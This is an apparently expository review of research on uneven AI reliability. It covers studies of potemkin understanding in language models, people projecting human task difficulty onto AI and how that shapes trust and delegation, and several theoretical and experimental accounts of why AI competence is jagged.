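Participants let the AI answer more often when they believed it was more accurate. This supports the last step of Vafa's framework, although use rose gradually with perceived accuracy instead of jumping at a threshold.

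### Why a definition is good evidence about a person

People can ask one another for an explanation instead of judging from whatever answers they happen to see. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) describes this as a quicker test than waiting for a track record. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the test works for language models.

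Mancoridis and her coauthors argue that people misunderstand a concept in only a few regular ways. For example, someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will give the wrong definition and write every haiku wrong in the same way. A few well-chosen questions can therefore rule out all the likely misunderstandings. They call such a set of questions a keystone.

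An interpretation f of a concept labels every possible definition or example as valid or invalid, and f* is the correct interpretation. A set of questions S is a keystone if f* is the only interpretation a person might hold that agrees with f* on all of S. But a model may hold an interpretation that no person would, and S is not designed to rule that out. If the model agrees with f* on S but not everywhere, it has what the paper calls potemkin understanding, named after the fake villages. Its exam score would still predict its score on similar exams, but not how well it could use the concept elsewhere.

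Some separate evidence suggests that models interpret things in unusual ways. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) describes a visual puzzle about which shape lies at the bottom of a stack. Claude Sonnet 4 solved it by picking the color that filled the smallest share of its surrounding rectangle. This rule fit every example but would fail on very similar puzzles where the bottom shape was not the sparsest. In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) asked people and models to infer the concept behind a few numbers. People used both rules and similarity and could generalize from a single example, while models relied more on mathematical rules and needed more examples.

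### Correct definitions, faulty use

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. Each model defined a concept, then tried to use it by classifying examples as genuine or not, generating an example under constraints, and editing an example to make it fit or not fit the concept. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognized that it didn't.

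The models defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The table shows how often they then failed to use a concept they had defined correctly. The paper doubles the classification figures so that guessing would score 100%, so the table halves them to show the actual share of wrong answers.

| | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% |
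| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven models | 28% | 40% | 40% |

When models defined a concept correctly, they generated a correct example of it 60% of the time. Since they nearly always defined the concept correctly, their overall success rate at generating examples must have been between 56.5% and 62.3%, however well they did after the few wrong definitions. A correct definition therefore raised the chance of a correct example by at most 3.5 percentage points above their overall rate. A test that models almost always pass can't do much to identify which concepts they can use.

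The team also tested whether the models' answers were consistent. Each model produced examples and non-examples of every concept, then judged them in a separate prompt. GPT-4o's judgments contradicted its earlier answers about 32% of the time, compared with less than 2% for the reasoning model o3-mini.

A second automatic test gave different results. After answering a benchmark question correctly, a model wrote five related questions, answered them, and graded both its own answers and versions to which it had added a subtle error. The grades were wrong about 31% of the time overall, and o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o. The paper calls its result a lower bound on potemkins, because a model may also approve its own wrong answers. But some wrong grades may come from a calculation error or a failed attempt to insert an error, neither of which necessarily means that the model misunderstands the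 concept.

### Objections to the failure rates

The most serious gap is that nobody gave the same tasks to people. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on LessWrong, objects that students often memorize definitions they can't apply. (The post also mistakenly halves all three failure rates, when the paper had doubled only the one for classification.) *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns against holding models to standards that people wouldn't meet. Mancoridis and her coauthors reply with examples of mistakes that people who understood the concept wouldn't make. But they selected those examples, which therefore can't show how often a person with a correct definition would fail to apply it.

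Some of the tasks also required more than understanding. One game theory prompt asked for a three-by-three table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes and no repeated numbers. A model or a person could understand Pareto optimality and still get the numbers wrong. Gemini 2.0 failed all of its game theory generation tasks but only 18% of its generation tasks on psychological biases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed none of the tasks on biases. Each model produced only one example per concept, so each rate is based on about ten answers.

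Some of the answer keys are debatable too. For psychological biases, the models judged posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and the answer key was the majority opinion of three psychologists. DeepSeek-R1's answers differed from the key 41% of the time, but it misclassified only 9% of the game theory examples, where the answers are more clear-cut.

A single definition may be too easy a test, so the researchers simulated a stricter one, in which a model also had to classify several examples correctly before they credited it with understanding. Models that passed the stricter test did only modestly better afterward. But the researchers measured this by whether a model got all ten further questions right, and a model with an independent 90% chance on each would do that only 35% of the time.

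None of these objections explains away GPT-4o's failed rhyme, and the rates are high enough that a correct definition was poor evidence that these models would use the concept correctly. But the contrast with human exams depends on the gap being much larger in models than in people, which remains unproven.

### Stating and applying in later models

Nobody appears to have repeated the potemkin tests on the leading models of 2026, but two studies from that year measured similar gaps in other models. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compared how well models recognize what a character knows or believes with how well they use this, for instance to predict what the character will do. On one benchmark, a Llama model was right 99.4% of the time about mental states but only 27.5% of the time when it had to use that knowledge. The gap was at most 8.5 points on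 a second benchmark, and on a third, Qwen did better at one applied task than at the questions testing understanding.

*Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) tested two small OpenAI models on market strategy. GPT-4.1-mini stated the right principle in 19% to 33% of cases, depending on the prompt, but acted correctly in only one of 135. GPT-5-mini did better, and with one type of prompt it stated the right principle and chose the right action equally often, in 26% of cases each. But in 15% of cases with that prompt, it stated the right principle and still chose the wrong action. These equal averages would therefore have misled a user who took a correct explanation as a sign that the model would follow it.

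## Judging AI by what people find hard

One respondent in the survey of changing beliefs revised an estimate because the model had got an easy question wrong. This is sound reasoning about people. A bookkeeper who can't add a column of small numbers probably can't prepare a tax return either, while one who misreads an obscure tax rule may still be excellent. The same reasoning works for an AI system only if the tasks that are easier for people are also easier for the system. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, studied people's tendency to assume that what is hard, easy or similar for them is so for an AI system too. They call this tendency human projection.

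### The ability model

People who reason this way rely on what Dreyfuss and Raux call the ability model. In a field such as mathematics, each worker (a person or an AI system) has a single level of ability, θ, and each task has a single level of difficulty, δ. The chance of success, p(θ, δ), rises with ability and falls with difficulty. The model also sets two conditions for any able worker and any weaker one. As tasks get harder:

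- the able worker's success rate grows relative to the weak worker's, so a hard success is a stronger sign of high ability than an easy one;
- the able worker's failure rate also grows relative to the weak worker's, so an easy failure is a stronger sign of low ability than a hard one.

The statistical models behind most standardized tests meet both conditions. (The February 2025 version of the paper prints the second inequality the wrong way round, but its predictions need it in this form.)

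Suppose a new worker is equally likely to be able or weak. An able worker fails 2% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones, and a weak worker fails 30% and 80%. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the worker is able after failing an easy task is

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.30) ≈ 6%,

and after failing a hard task it is

0.40 / (0.40 + 0.80) ≈ 33%.

Failing an easy task is stronger evidence that a worker is weak than failing a hard one, because a weak worker is 15 times as likely as an able one to fail the easy task but only twice as likely to fail the hard one.

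Now suppose the worker is an AI system whose failures are unrelated to how hard people find the tasks. An able system fails 21% of all tasks and a weak one fails 55%, the same averages as before. The table compares what a person would conclude by applying the human figures to the AI with what the evidence supports.

| The system has just | Chance that it is able, by the human figures | Chance that it is able, by its own figures |
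|---|---|---|
| Failed an easy task | 6% | 28% |
| Failed a hard task | 33% | 28% |
| Succeeded at an easy task | 58% | 64% |
| Succeeded at a hard task | 75% | 64% |

The person's forecasts for the next task are also wrong in both directions. After the system fails an easy task, the person expects it to succeed at 72% of easy tasks and 23% of hard ones, but the correct figure is 54% for both.

Projection can also be partial. Dreyfuss and Raux write the difficulty a person believes a task has for the AI as

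λ × (difficulty for people) + (1 − λ) × (difficulty for the AI),

where λ runs from 0, no projection, to 1, full projection. They show how a sensible person could end up with a high λ. Suppose the person starts from the assumption that AI difficulty is close to human difficulty, typically within 10 points on a 100-point scale, and then gets a rough impression of how hard the task really is for the AI, which is typically off by 20 points. The best way to combine the two gives λ = 20² / (20² + 10²) = 0.8. For this reason the authors don't say whether projection is an error. If there is one, it lies in the assumption that the two kinds of difficulty are so close.

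### School mathematics

To test for projection, Dreyfuss and Raux used 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international mathematics test for pupils in fourth grade, eighth grade and high school. They measured how hard each problem was for people by the share of adults who got it wrong, with an average of about 40 adults per problem. In August 2023, they gave each problem once to ChatGPT 3.5, which answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for people. ChatGPT failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of human difficulty, so that difficulty did not help predict which problems it would get wrong. The model is now very old, and how closely human and model difficulty match depends on the tasks compared, but the experiment needed only one system for which they did not match.

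In a December 2023 study, 911 people forecast ChatGPT's results and another 222 forecast those of a randomly chosen person. Each participant solved ten problems and gave the percentage chance that ChatGPT, or the other person, had answered each one correctly. Accurate forecasts earned a small bonus.

On average, participants' forecasts for ChatGPT were very close, at 80% correct compared with an actual 82%. But they gave it about a 90% chance of solving the problems easiest for people and a 65% chance on the hardest, although it got about 80% right in both groups. For every 10-point increase in human difficulty, forecasts fell by 3.2 points for ChatGPT and 6.5 points for a person.

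Forecasts for ChatGPT fell less steeply with difficulty than forecasts for people. This may be because participants only partly projected human difficulty onto ChatGPT, or because they thought machines were better at mathematics in general, which would raise forecasts most for hard problems. To separate these explanations, the researchers looked at the tenth of participants with the highest opinion of other people's mathematics. Their forecasts for people fell by 3.5 points per 10 points of difficulty, almost the same rate as the forecasts for ChatGPT. Much of the difference is therefore probably due to a belief that machines are good at mathematics.

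The participants then forecast how ChatGPT would do on one more hard problem, saw how it had done on a different problem, and revised the forecast. As the ability model predicts, a success raised their forecasts more when the problem they saw was hard, and a failure lowered them more when it was easy. By the paper's estimates, a typical hard success raised forecasts about 13 points more than a typical easy one, while an easy failure lowered them only about 5 points more than a hard one. The bookkeeper's kind of inference, from an easy mistake to low ability, was therefore the weaker effect. One reason may be that the problem people had to forecast was also hard. A hard failure resembled it more closely than an easy one did, which could have offset part of the difference.

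### All or nothing

Projection can also distort decisions about which tasks to give to AI. Dreyfuss and Raux imagine a firm with two tasks, one easy for people and one hard for them, and an AI system that can do either. The firm knows how good people are at both tasks, projects fully, and learns about the AI only from the tasks it assigns to the system.

Suppose the firm tries the AI on the hard task and finds that it beats people. If the firm assumes a single scale of ability, it must conclude that the AI has more ability than people. It then expects the AI to beat them at the easy task as well, and hands over both. If the AI had done worse than people, the firm would have concluded that it was worse at everything and stopped using it. Using the AI for one task and people for the other therefore never lasts, even when it would be the best arrangement. But a firm that doesn't use AI at all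 can always continue that way, because it never sees evidence against its low opinion of the system.

The firm can also keep using the AI for everything, even though it then sees results from both tasks. It estimates a single level of ability that best fits all the results. If the AI is far better than people at the hard task and slightly worse at the easy one, this estimate is above the human level, and the firm attributes the poor results on the easy task to bad luck. In an extension of the model where AI keeps improving, the firm adopts it too late and then gives it too much work.

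In August 2024 the researchers tested part of this argument. Participants made 60 choices, half on grade-school problems and half on high-school problems. Each time they gave the problem to a person or an AI, then saw whether the answer was correct. At the end they decided who should do ten more problems of each type. These are the success rates in the experiment and the expected results of each decision.

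| Decision | Grade-school problems | High-school problems | Expected correct out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People for everything | 78% | 23% | 10.1 |
| AI for everything | 66% | 66% | 13.2 |
| People for grade school, AI for high school | 78% | 66% | 14.4 |

One group of 59 people saw the AI presented as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. Another 58 saw it described in impersonal language as a "black box". Dreyfuss and Raux expected the human-like presentation to encourage projection. In the Morgan group, 34% used the AI for everything, compared with 15% of the black-box group. The Morgan group was also less likely to make the best decision (55% against 73%).

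The result fits the theory, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. People in the black-box group also expected less of the AI from the start. Someone who lowers their expectations of the AI on all problems will stop using it for the grade-school ones first, because its lead on the high-school ones is so large. That alone would lead to fewer decisions to use AI for everything and more good decisions. The difference between the groups remained after a statistical adjustment for participants' initial expectations, but with so few people, the adjustment can't rule out much.

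An earlier round with 309 people also found that fewer people in the black-box group used AI for everything, but it did not find that more of them made the best decision. The researchers attributed this to participants misjudging which set of problems was harder for people, so they labeled the sets by school level in the second round. The evidence for better decisions therefore comes only from the second round, which had fewer participants.

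Most participants also did not project fully. Even with Morgan, 55% settled on the divided arrangement that the theory rules out for a full projector. The mistake of giving everything to the AI lost only about one correct answer in 20, while giving everything to people would have lost more than four.

### Useless answers to parents' questions

People may also project onto AI their own sense of which things are alike. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on ParentData.org, a website for current and expectant parents. Dewey matches each user's question to the closest one in a prepared set and shows that question's answer, which a human team has checked. When Dewey goes wrong, it typically gives a good answer to a different question from the one the user asked.

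When an AI system's answer doesn't match the question, some mismatches can look much stranger than others. If a user asks which brand of car seat to buy, the system might explain where in the car to install one, or it might discuss brands of baby food. Neither answer helps, but a distracted person could easily give the first, and hardly anyone would give the second.

The researchers assembled five pairs of exchanges from real conversations. In each pair, two users had asked the same thing and both had received useless answers. One group of parents rated how useful the answers were, and another rated how likely a reasonable person would be to misunderstand the question in that way. The answers in each pair were about equally useless but differed clearly in how understandable the mistake was.

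In the main experiment, 905 current or expecting parents read three conversations in which Dewey had done well and then two in which it had failed. Half saw the more understandable failures and half saw the stranger ones. Trust fell in both groups, but it fell 75% more among those who saw the stranger failures, and their estimates of Dewey's accuracy fell 80% more. When offered a link to either the chatbot or a collection of articles, 39% of those who had seen the stranger failures chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of those who had seen the stranger failures used it (about 6 people), compared with 3.3% of the others (about 15). Because these numbers are so small, the difference in use is much less certain than the difference in trust.

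The authors argue that parents learned the wrong lesson, because parents rated most of Dewey's answers as very useful and a strange mismatch doesn't indicate a bad system. The experiment shows that people react to how human a mistake looks, but showing that they are wrong to do so would require comparing many chatbots to see whether the ones that make stranger mistakes also make more of them. A parent who didn't know about Dewey's matching method could reasonably suspect that they do.

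### Errors on simple and complex diagrams

In a later experiment, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) looked for the same reaction to mistakes on easy tasks and mostly did not find it. They had 577 American adults watch an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, such as a chain of three boxes or a seven-box chart with a fork. The tool failed one, three or five times, always on the simplest diagrams for some participants and always on the most complex for others.

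Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with instructions they wrote themselves. Each success earned them 50 cents. For each diagram, a computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. Under this rule, the best strategy is to bid what you think using the tool is worth, so someone who thinks it has a 60% chance of success and doesn't mind risk should bid 30 cents.

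The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. It was 23 cents when the errors were on simple diagrams and 25 when they were on complex ones. The estimated effect of difficulty was about 1 cent, with a margin of error of roughly 2 cents, so it could be zero or as large as the effect of two extra errors.

Bids were also an insensitive measure, so an effect of difficulty would have to be quite large to show up clearly in them. The tool's success rate was 90% for the group that saw one error and 50% for the group that saw five, which should have cut its value by 20 cents per diagram, but bids fell by only 6 cents. On a questionnaire about how useful they expected AI to be, people did rate it lower after errors on simple diagrams than after errors on difficult ones. Bids from people who rarely read or watch anything about AI also fell more after errors on simple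 diagrams, at least when there were five errors, but the researchers found this while exploring the data and had not predicted it.

Anthis and colleagues explain the result by separating two properties of a jagged frontier. Alignment is how well the frontier matches what the user expected, and clarity is how sure the user is about where it lies. A frontier that matches expectations becomes clear after a few examples. A frontier that doesn't match them can still become clear if the pattern is easy to spot or the user has enough experience.

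In their experiment the pattern was easy to spot in both groups, because the diagrams came in order of complexity and the failures were all at one end. Someone who had watched the tool fail at the simplest diagrams could have bid less on simple ones and more on complex ones, leaving their average bid about the same. The frontier would then have been surprising but clear, and such a surprise needn't reduce use. The researchers suggest testing this by hiding the pattern, for instance by making the tool fail at random or on diagrams whose labels contain unusual characters. They expect the loss of clarity to discourage use more than the mismatch with expectations did.

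This would also explain why Dewey's strange answers did more damage. A parent who sees Dewey answer a question about car seats with advice on baby food can't tell which question it will get wrong next.

### One ability for every topic

The ability model assumes that a worker has a single level of ability within a field. People seem to apply this assumption more widely to AI than to one another. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, gave 203 people 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of a partner, either another person or an AI system. The researchers chose AI systems that were about as accurate on each topic as the human partners.

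Participants who never learned the true scores expected the AI to get three more questions right per set than they did, and another person to get 0.8 more. The others, who saw the true scores after every set, learned that their partner was better at some topics than others. They still expected the AI's abilities to rise and fall together much more than a person's, although the actual patterns were nearly the same.

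Participants paired with a weak AI at first underrated it on mathematics and video games and overrated it on the other two topics. When they saw that it did worse overall than they expected, they lowered their estimates for all four topics, including the two where they had already underrated it. After 16 sets, their estimates for each topic were still too close to the AI's overall average.

The study supports one half of the account in Dreyfuss and Raux and complicates the other. Participants tended to think the AI has a single general ability, which would make all-or-nothing decisions sensible. But they can't have taken this idea from how they judge people, because they expected people to be less uniform. They also relied less on their own experience when judging the AI. Participants who thought they had done badly on a set lowered their estimate of another person's score but hardly changed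 their estimate of the AI's. On trivia at least, people only partly projected difficulty onto the AI, as may also have happened in mathematics, and their belief in one general ability had some other source.

### Whether experience corrects the mistakes

Participants in the trivia experiment did most of their learning in the first four to six sets, and their judgments were still far from accurate when the learning slowed. After 16 sets, they still rated the stronger AI systems about 0.6 questions per set above equally accurate people.

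Revising beliefs only half as far as Bayes' rule prescribes, as participants did in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, would have much the same effect. Suppose someone is 80% confident that an AI system will answer correctly, gives that belief the weight of four earlier answers, and then sees the system get only three of ten answers right. Under Bayes' rule, their confidence should fall to 44%. Someone who moves half as far ends up at 62% and would still use the system for anything that needs better-than-even odds.

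In that experiment, participants who scored higher on an AI literacy questionnaire began each task with higher expectations of the assistant. At a given level of belief in the AI, greater confidence in their own ability made people less likely to hand over a question.

Everyday use of AI may teach people little about how it differs from them. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, asked 300 people to make nine economic choices and then to predict what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf. The choices had no right answer, so the study concerns how people project their preferences onto AI rather than their sense of what is difficult. Participants gave an average of 27 tokens out of 100 to a stranger and predicted that GPT-4o would give 32, but it gave 49. On a gamble with a 35% chance of tripling the stake, they bet 32 tokens and predicted 36, while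 GPT-4o bet 12. In all nine problems, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Participants who were generous themselves also expected GPT-4o to be generous.

In the April 2026 version of their paper, He and colleagues report no evidence that people with more experience of generative AI predicted its choices better or projected their own choices onto it substantially less. But the participants received no feedback during the experiment, and people who use chatbots rarely see how one would split 100 tokens with a stranger. The finding is evidence that general experience with AI does not replace seeing its results on the task in question.

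Participants in the delegation experiment had much better conditions for learning. Colored borders marked each problem's type, participants found out immediately whether they had chosen correctly, and the AI's success rate never changed. Most worked out which problems to give the AI. An office worker who asks one chatbot for a summary, a formula and a legal opinion gets no such labels, and may never find out whether the legal opinion was correct.

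## Why reliability can be uneven between neighbouring tasks

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, models jaggedness mathematically as a problem of information. Users can find out how good an AI system is on average, but not how good it is on the task in front of them. For example, an office worker may know that a chatbot is usually right without knowing which of its answers to trust.

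### Known points on a line

In Gans's model every task is a point x on a line, and its correct answer is a number Y(x). There are three main assumptions:

- The correct answers follow a random walk. The difference between the answers at two points has a variance equal to the distance between them, so nearby tasks usually have similar answers.
- The system knows the correct answer at scattered points, which fall at random with an average of λ points per unit of length.
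- Between two known points, the system makes the best possible estimate, which lies on a straight line between the two known answers.

If a task lies a distance a from the known point on its left and b from the one on its right, the variance of the system's error is

σ²(x) = ab / (a + b).

This is zero at a known point and largest midway between two neighbouring known points. It is 0.5 in the middle of a gap of length 2 and 0.125 in the middle of a gap of length 0.5.

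Using the system on a task is worth 1 − σ²(x)/q to the user, and not using it is worth 0. Here q is the user's tolerance for error, which is high when mistakes do little harm or are easy to catch. The user doesn't observe σ²(x).

### Wide gaps hold more tasks

Suppose there is one known point per unit of length, so the average gap has length 1. The mean error variance within a gap of length X is X/6. An evaluator who weighted every gap equally would therefore report an average of 1/6.

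A randomly chosen task is more likely to fall in a wide gap than in a narrow one, an effect statisticians call the inspection paradox. Gans compares this to a bridge with one span of 2 meters and one of 8. The average span is 5 meters, but someone crossing the bridge covers 80% of the distance on the long span, so the span they are on averages 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 meters over the crossing.

When points fall at random at rate 1, gap lengths have density e^(−X). Weighting each gap by its length gives the density X e^(−X), which has a mean of 2. The average error variance at a random task is therefore 2/6, or 1/3, twice the evaluator's figure of 1/6.

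| | One known point per unit | Two known points per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap | 1 | 1/2 |
| Average gap around a random task | 2 | 1 |
| Error variance, averaged over gaps | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| Error variance at a random task | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Ratio of the two variances | 2 | 2 |
| Share of tasks with error variance above 1/3 | 38% | 12% |

Gans argues that the constant ratio helps explain why AI systems still fail in surprising ways as their benchmark scores improve. But his formulas also imply, as the last row shows, that errors too large for a given user become much rarer. The model therefore explains why errors stay uneven relative to their average, but it doesn't explain why serious failures would stay common.

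The difference between the two averages can lead to a bad purchase. For a user with a tolerance of 1/4, the evaluator's figure implies that the system is worth 1 − (1/6)/(1/4) = 1/3 per task, but its actual average value is 1 − (1/3)/(1/4) = −1/3.

The ratio equals 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of gap length divided by its mean, so it is 1 when points are evenly spaced and rises as gap lengths become more uneven. Developers therefore reduce users' average error most by filling the widest gaps. Adding a known point in the middle of a gap reduces that error 16 times as much if the gap is four times as wide, though a benchmark that weights gaps equally would score both additions the same.

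The factor of 2 does not estimate how much real benchmarks overstate AI performance. Some benchmarks understate it, such as Humanity's Last Exam, which kept only questions that had made a model fail. Gans also assumes that users' tasks are spread evenly along the line. If people mostly ask about subjects that they also write a lot about, training text will be densest where they need it, and a typical task may lie in a narrow gap. Weighting benchmark results by what users ask, as Gans suggests, would help in either case.

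### Learning where the system works

Users would benefit from seeing the local error, σ²(x), even if the system stayed the same. With one known point per unit and a tolerance of 1/3, a user who relied on the system for every task would gain nothing on average. A user who could see the local error, and relied on the system only where σ²(x) was 1/3 or less, would gain about 0.34 per task, a third of the gain from perfect answers.

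Most users have to learn where AI is reliable by checking its answers. Gans supposes that they assume similar tasks have similar errors and always test the task they are least sure about. After t tests, their greatest remaining uncertainty about any task is at most roughly proportional to γₜ/t, where γₜ is the most information that t tests could give them. When tasks can differ in more ways, γₜ grows faster, so this limit falls more slowly. In one case the paper covers, where errors can change relatively sharply between similar tasks, halving the limit takes about four times as many tests if tasks differ in one respect, but about 2,000 times as many if they differ in ten.

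This is a ceiling on how much uncertainty remains, so it guarantees a minimum rate of learning but doesn't rule out faster learning, even though Gans calls it a "speed limit". It fits the delegation experiment in the previous section, where most people quickly learned what to give the AI when every problem carried one of two labels.

Cautious users may stop learning what else the system can do. If they use it only where they are confident it works, they get evidence only about those tasks and similar ones. A new version could improve greatly on other tasks and they would not find out. Dreyfuss and Raux describe a firm that never uses AI and has a similar problem. Gans assumes that new versions never do worse on any task. If a new version can do worse, users also need to recheck the tasks they already trust it to do.

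### What the line leaves out

Real tasks differ along many dimensions, so each known point has a region around it instead of a gap on either side. A random task is still more likely to fall in a large region, but the average error need not double.

Gans's model also places tasks on a line with only one measure of distance. Moving a small distance along it changes the error variance by no more than that distance, so tasks that are very close together always have nearly the same reliability. A sudden failure on a nearly identical task can happen only if the two tasks look close to a person but are far apart for the system, as with "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" and "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" Gans allows for users who misjudge which tasks are similar, but doesn't explain why tasks that look similar to them would be far apart for the system.

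Finally, the model assumes that the system makes the best use of what it knows, so every error comes from a gap in its knowledge. Researchers can test this assumption in small networks because they control everything the networks learn.

### A puzzle solver that fails on easy boards

Bhatia trained the sliding-puzzle model described in the first section on solutions to a million randomly scrambled boards. The model solved 99.9% of new random boards. But when the board was one move from solved, it made a few moves before trying to move a tile that couldn't move. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to end the game. It assigned its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

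A gap in the training data explains this well. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of being solved, so a million training boards probably included none. Unlike the gaps that matter most in Gans's model, this one contains so few boards that random testing would almost never find it. It matters only because people don't choose boards at random, and an almost solved board is a natural first test.

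Larger models have made similar mistakes. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) found that leading models solved well-known puzzles but tended to fail versions made trivially easy, even when they could solve other problems with the same logic. The errors showed signs that the models had memorized the original puzzles, and a lack of easy examples is a less likely cause. Newer models still make such errors, but these made up only a small share of failures on Humanity's First Exam.

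### A game in which every error can be found

*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) shows more about causes because its experiments change how a network uses information while keeping its training examples the same.

The networks learned a game. In each round, four records add amounts to five slots, and only the total in slot 1 matters. A total of 12 or less is low, 24 or more is high, and anything between is neutral. A high total switches a hidden setting on, a low one switches it off, and a neutral one leaves it alone. When the setting is off, the next round has a 50% chance of being low and a 25% chance each of being neutral or high. When it is on, the chances of low and high are swapped. The network has to state these odds, so it must add the amounts, classify the total and remember the setting. The game is small enough for Tsiokos to check all 24,435 possible sets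 of totals.

In ordinary play, the networks' average error was at most about 2% of the error of a predictor that had access to the current round but not the earlier ones. But on specially constructed sequences, their worst predictions were off by about 25 percentage points, as much as if they had treated the hidden setting as its opposite.

Three later networks misclassified 58, 328 and 87 sets of totals. More than 90% of these had a slot 1 total within one unit of 12 or 24, where a tiny change in the input can change the category. Adding more training examples near the cutoffs didn't consistently solve the problem, which suggests that a shortage of them wasn't the whole cause.

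Other changes had large effects in some or all of the three runs. The table gives the number of misclassified sets in each run.

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Feed the network's own estimates of the totals into its prediction | 331, 725, 637 | 117, 43, 39 |
| Supply exact totals with a separate input for each possible value, instead of as plain numbers | 317, 121, 10 | 0, 0, 2 |
| Train on the exact odds instead of on what happened next | 58, 328, 87 | 2, 1, 149 |

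Gans's model can't account for the first two results. The training examples, and therefore the gaps, were the same, but the number of errors fell by a factor of up to 17 in the first comparison and by even more in the second. A network can have the right information and still fail to use it. Even with exact totals, some networks failed particular tests that allowed an error of 2 percentage points. The errors Tsiokos reports for them were small, about 2 to 6 points, but remain unexplained.

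These networks had only about 40,000 parameters (adjustable numbers), and each condition had three runs, so the effect sizes are weak evidence about large models. The experiment also doesn't show how often large errors occur in ordinary use. The general lesson probably extends to large models, because they also sometimes fail to use information they have, as when Calderon's models couldn't recall stored facts in reverse.

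### Missing abilities

*Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) proposes that AI capability is jagged because AI lacks certain human abilities, such as monitoring one's own work, changing strategy, learning throughout life and understanding other people. These abilities shape what people do but leave few direct traces in text, so models trained on text learn them poorly.

In their main example, they asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, ten times each, to write a web page for practicing three chess positions in which one move gives checkmate. None did this reliably, and the most common problem was invalid positions. A chess library could have caught the mistake, but even repeated feedback didn't lead Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to change its approach. The researchers see this as a failure to monitor its work and change strategy. They also had GPT-5.2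 sort the 37 benchmarks used in the launches of three leading models in late 2025, and found that few tested the abilities on their list.

Mineault and colleagues also find evidence about error recovery in METR's time horizons, which are the task lengths at which an agent succeeds at a given rate. If an agent had a constant risk of failing at each stage of a task, its 80% horizon would be about 0.32 times its 50% horizon. A lower ratio suggests that the risk falls as the task goes on. The ratio for models has been about 0.2 since GPT-4, compared with 0.04 for people, while the models' 50% horizon has risen from 4 minutes to 16 hours. Mineault and colleagues conclude that models now make fewer errors per step but still recover from them less well than people do. However, the ratio also falls when a test mixes tasks that an agent always completes with tasks that it never completes, and METR's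 results include many of both, so the ratio is weak evidence about recovery.

Missing abilities of this kind also can't explain most failures on Humanity's First Exam, which come from misreading pictures. According to Mineault and colleagues, AI has mastered visual perception and made partial progress on scene understanding.

### Uneven training

Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, explain jaggedness by how training divides a limited budget. If a training step changes ability i by dᵢ, that ability's share of the step is

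Eᵢ = |dᵢ| / (|d₁| + |d₂| + … + |dₘ|),

where m is the number of abilities. Abilities that the training task hardly rewards receive small shares and develop slowly. The trade-off is milder when two abilities improve in similar directions, because training one then also helps the other.

According to Shu and Wei's main theorem, abilities that receive persistently unequal shares of training effort must make unequal gains. But this doesn't follow from their assumptions, which allow training effort to be more productive at some times than at others. An ability that received half as much effort as another could still improve by the same amount if its effort was twice as productive. Shu and Wei ran no experiments to test whether this happens.

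Tsiokos's networks offer some support for the general idea. After training, a simple classifier could read the slot 1 total from a network's internal activity 97–98% of the time, up from 26–37% before. For the four slots that didn't affect the prediction, its accuracy fell from 24–37% to 5–10%. In a different version of the game that required all five totals, the classifier could read each of them 88–95% of the time.

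### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The two explanations overlap, because Mineault and colleagues blame the missing abilities on missing training data. They differ on whether failures at unrelated tasks have a common cause. The forum post *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* argues that such failures do. It concedes that training on each failed task would fix that failure. But the models did not learn these simple tasks from all their other training, and the post takes this as a sign that they lack core abilities. Uneven training would produce the same failures, though, if little of that other training improved the skills these tasks need.

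A better test would give two copies of a model equal amounts of extra training, one on making chess pages and the other on checking its own work in tasks unrelated to chess. If the model lacked a general ability to monitor its work, the second copy should improve at chess pages, spreadsheets and many other tasks it hadn't been trained on, while the first should improve mainly at chess pages.

Shu and Wei could also explain broad improvement, by saying that learning to check work improves the model in the same direction as learning many other skills. To test their account, researchers would need to choose the abilities and measure these overlaps before the extra training, then see whether the overlaps predicted which tasks improved. Shu and Wei also predict that unequal shares early in training will forecast later unevenness better than model size does.

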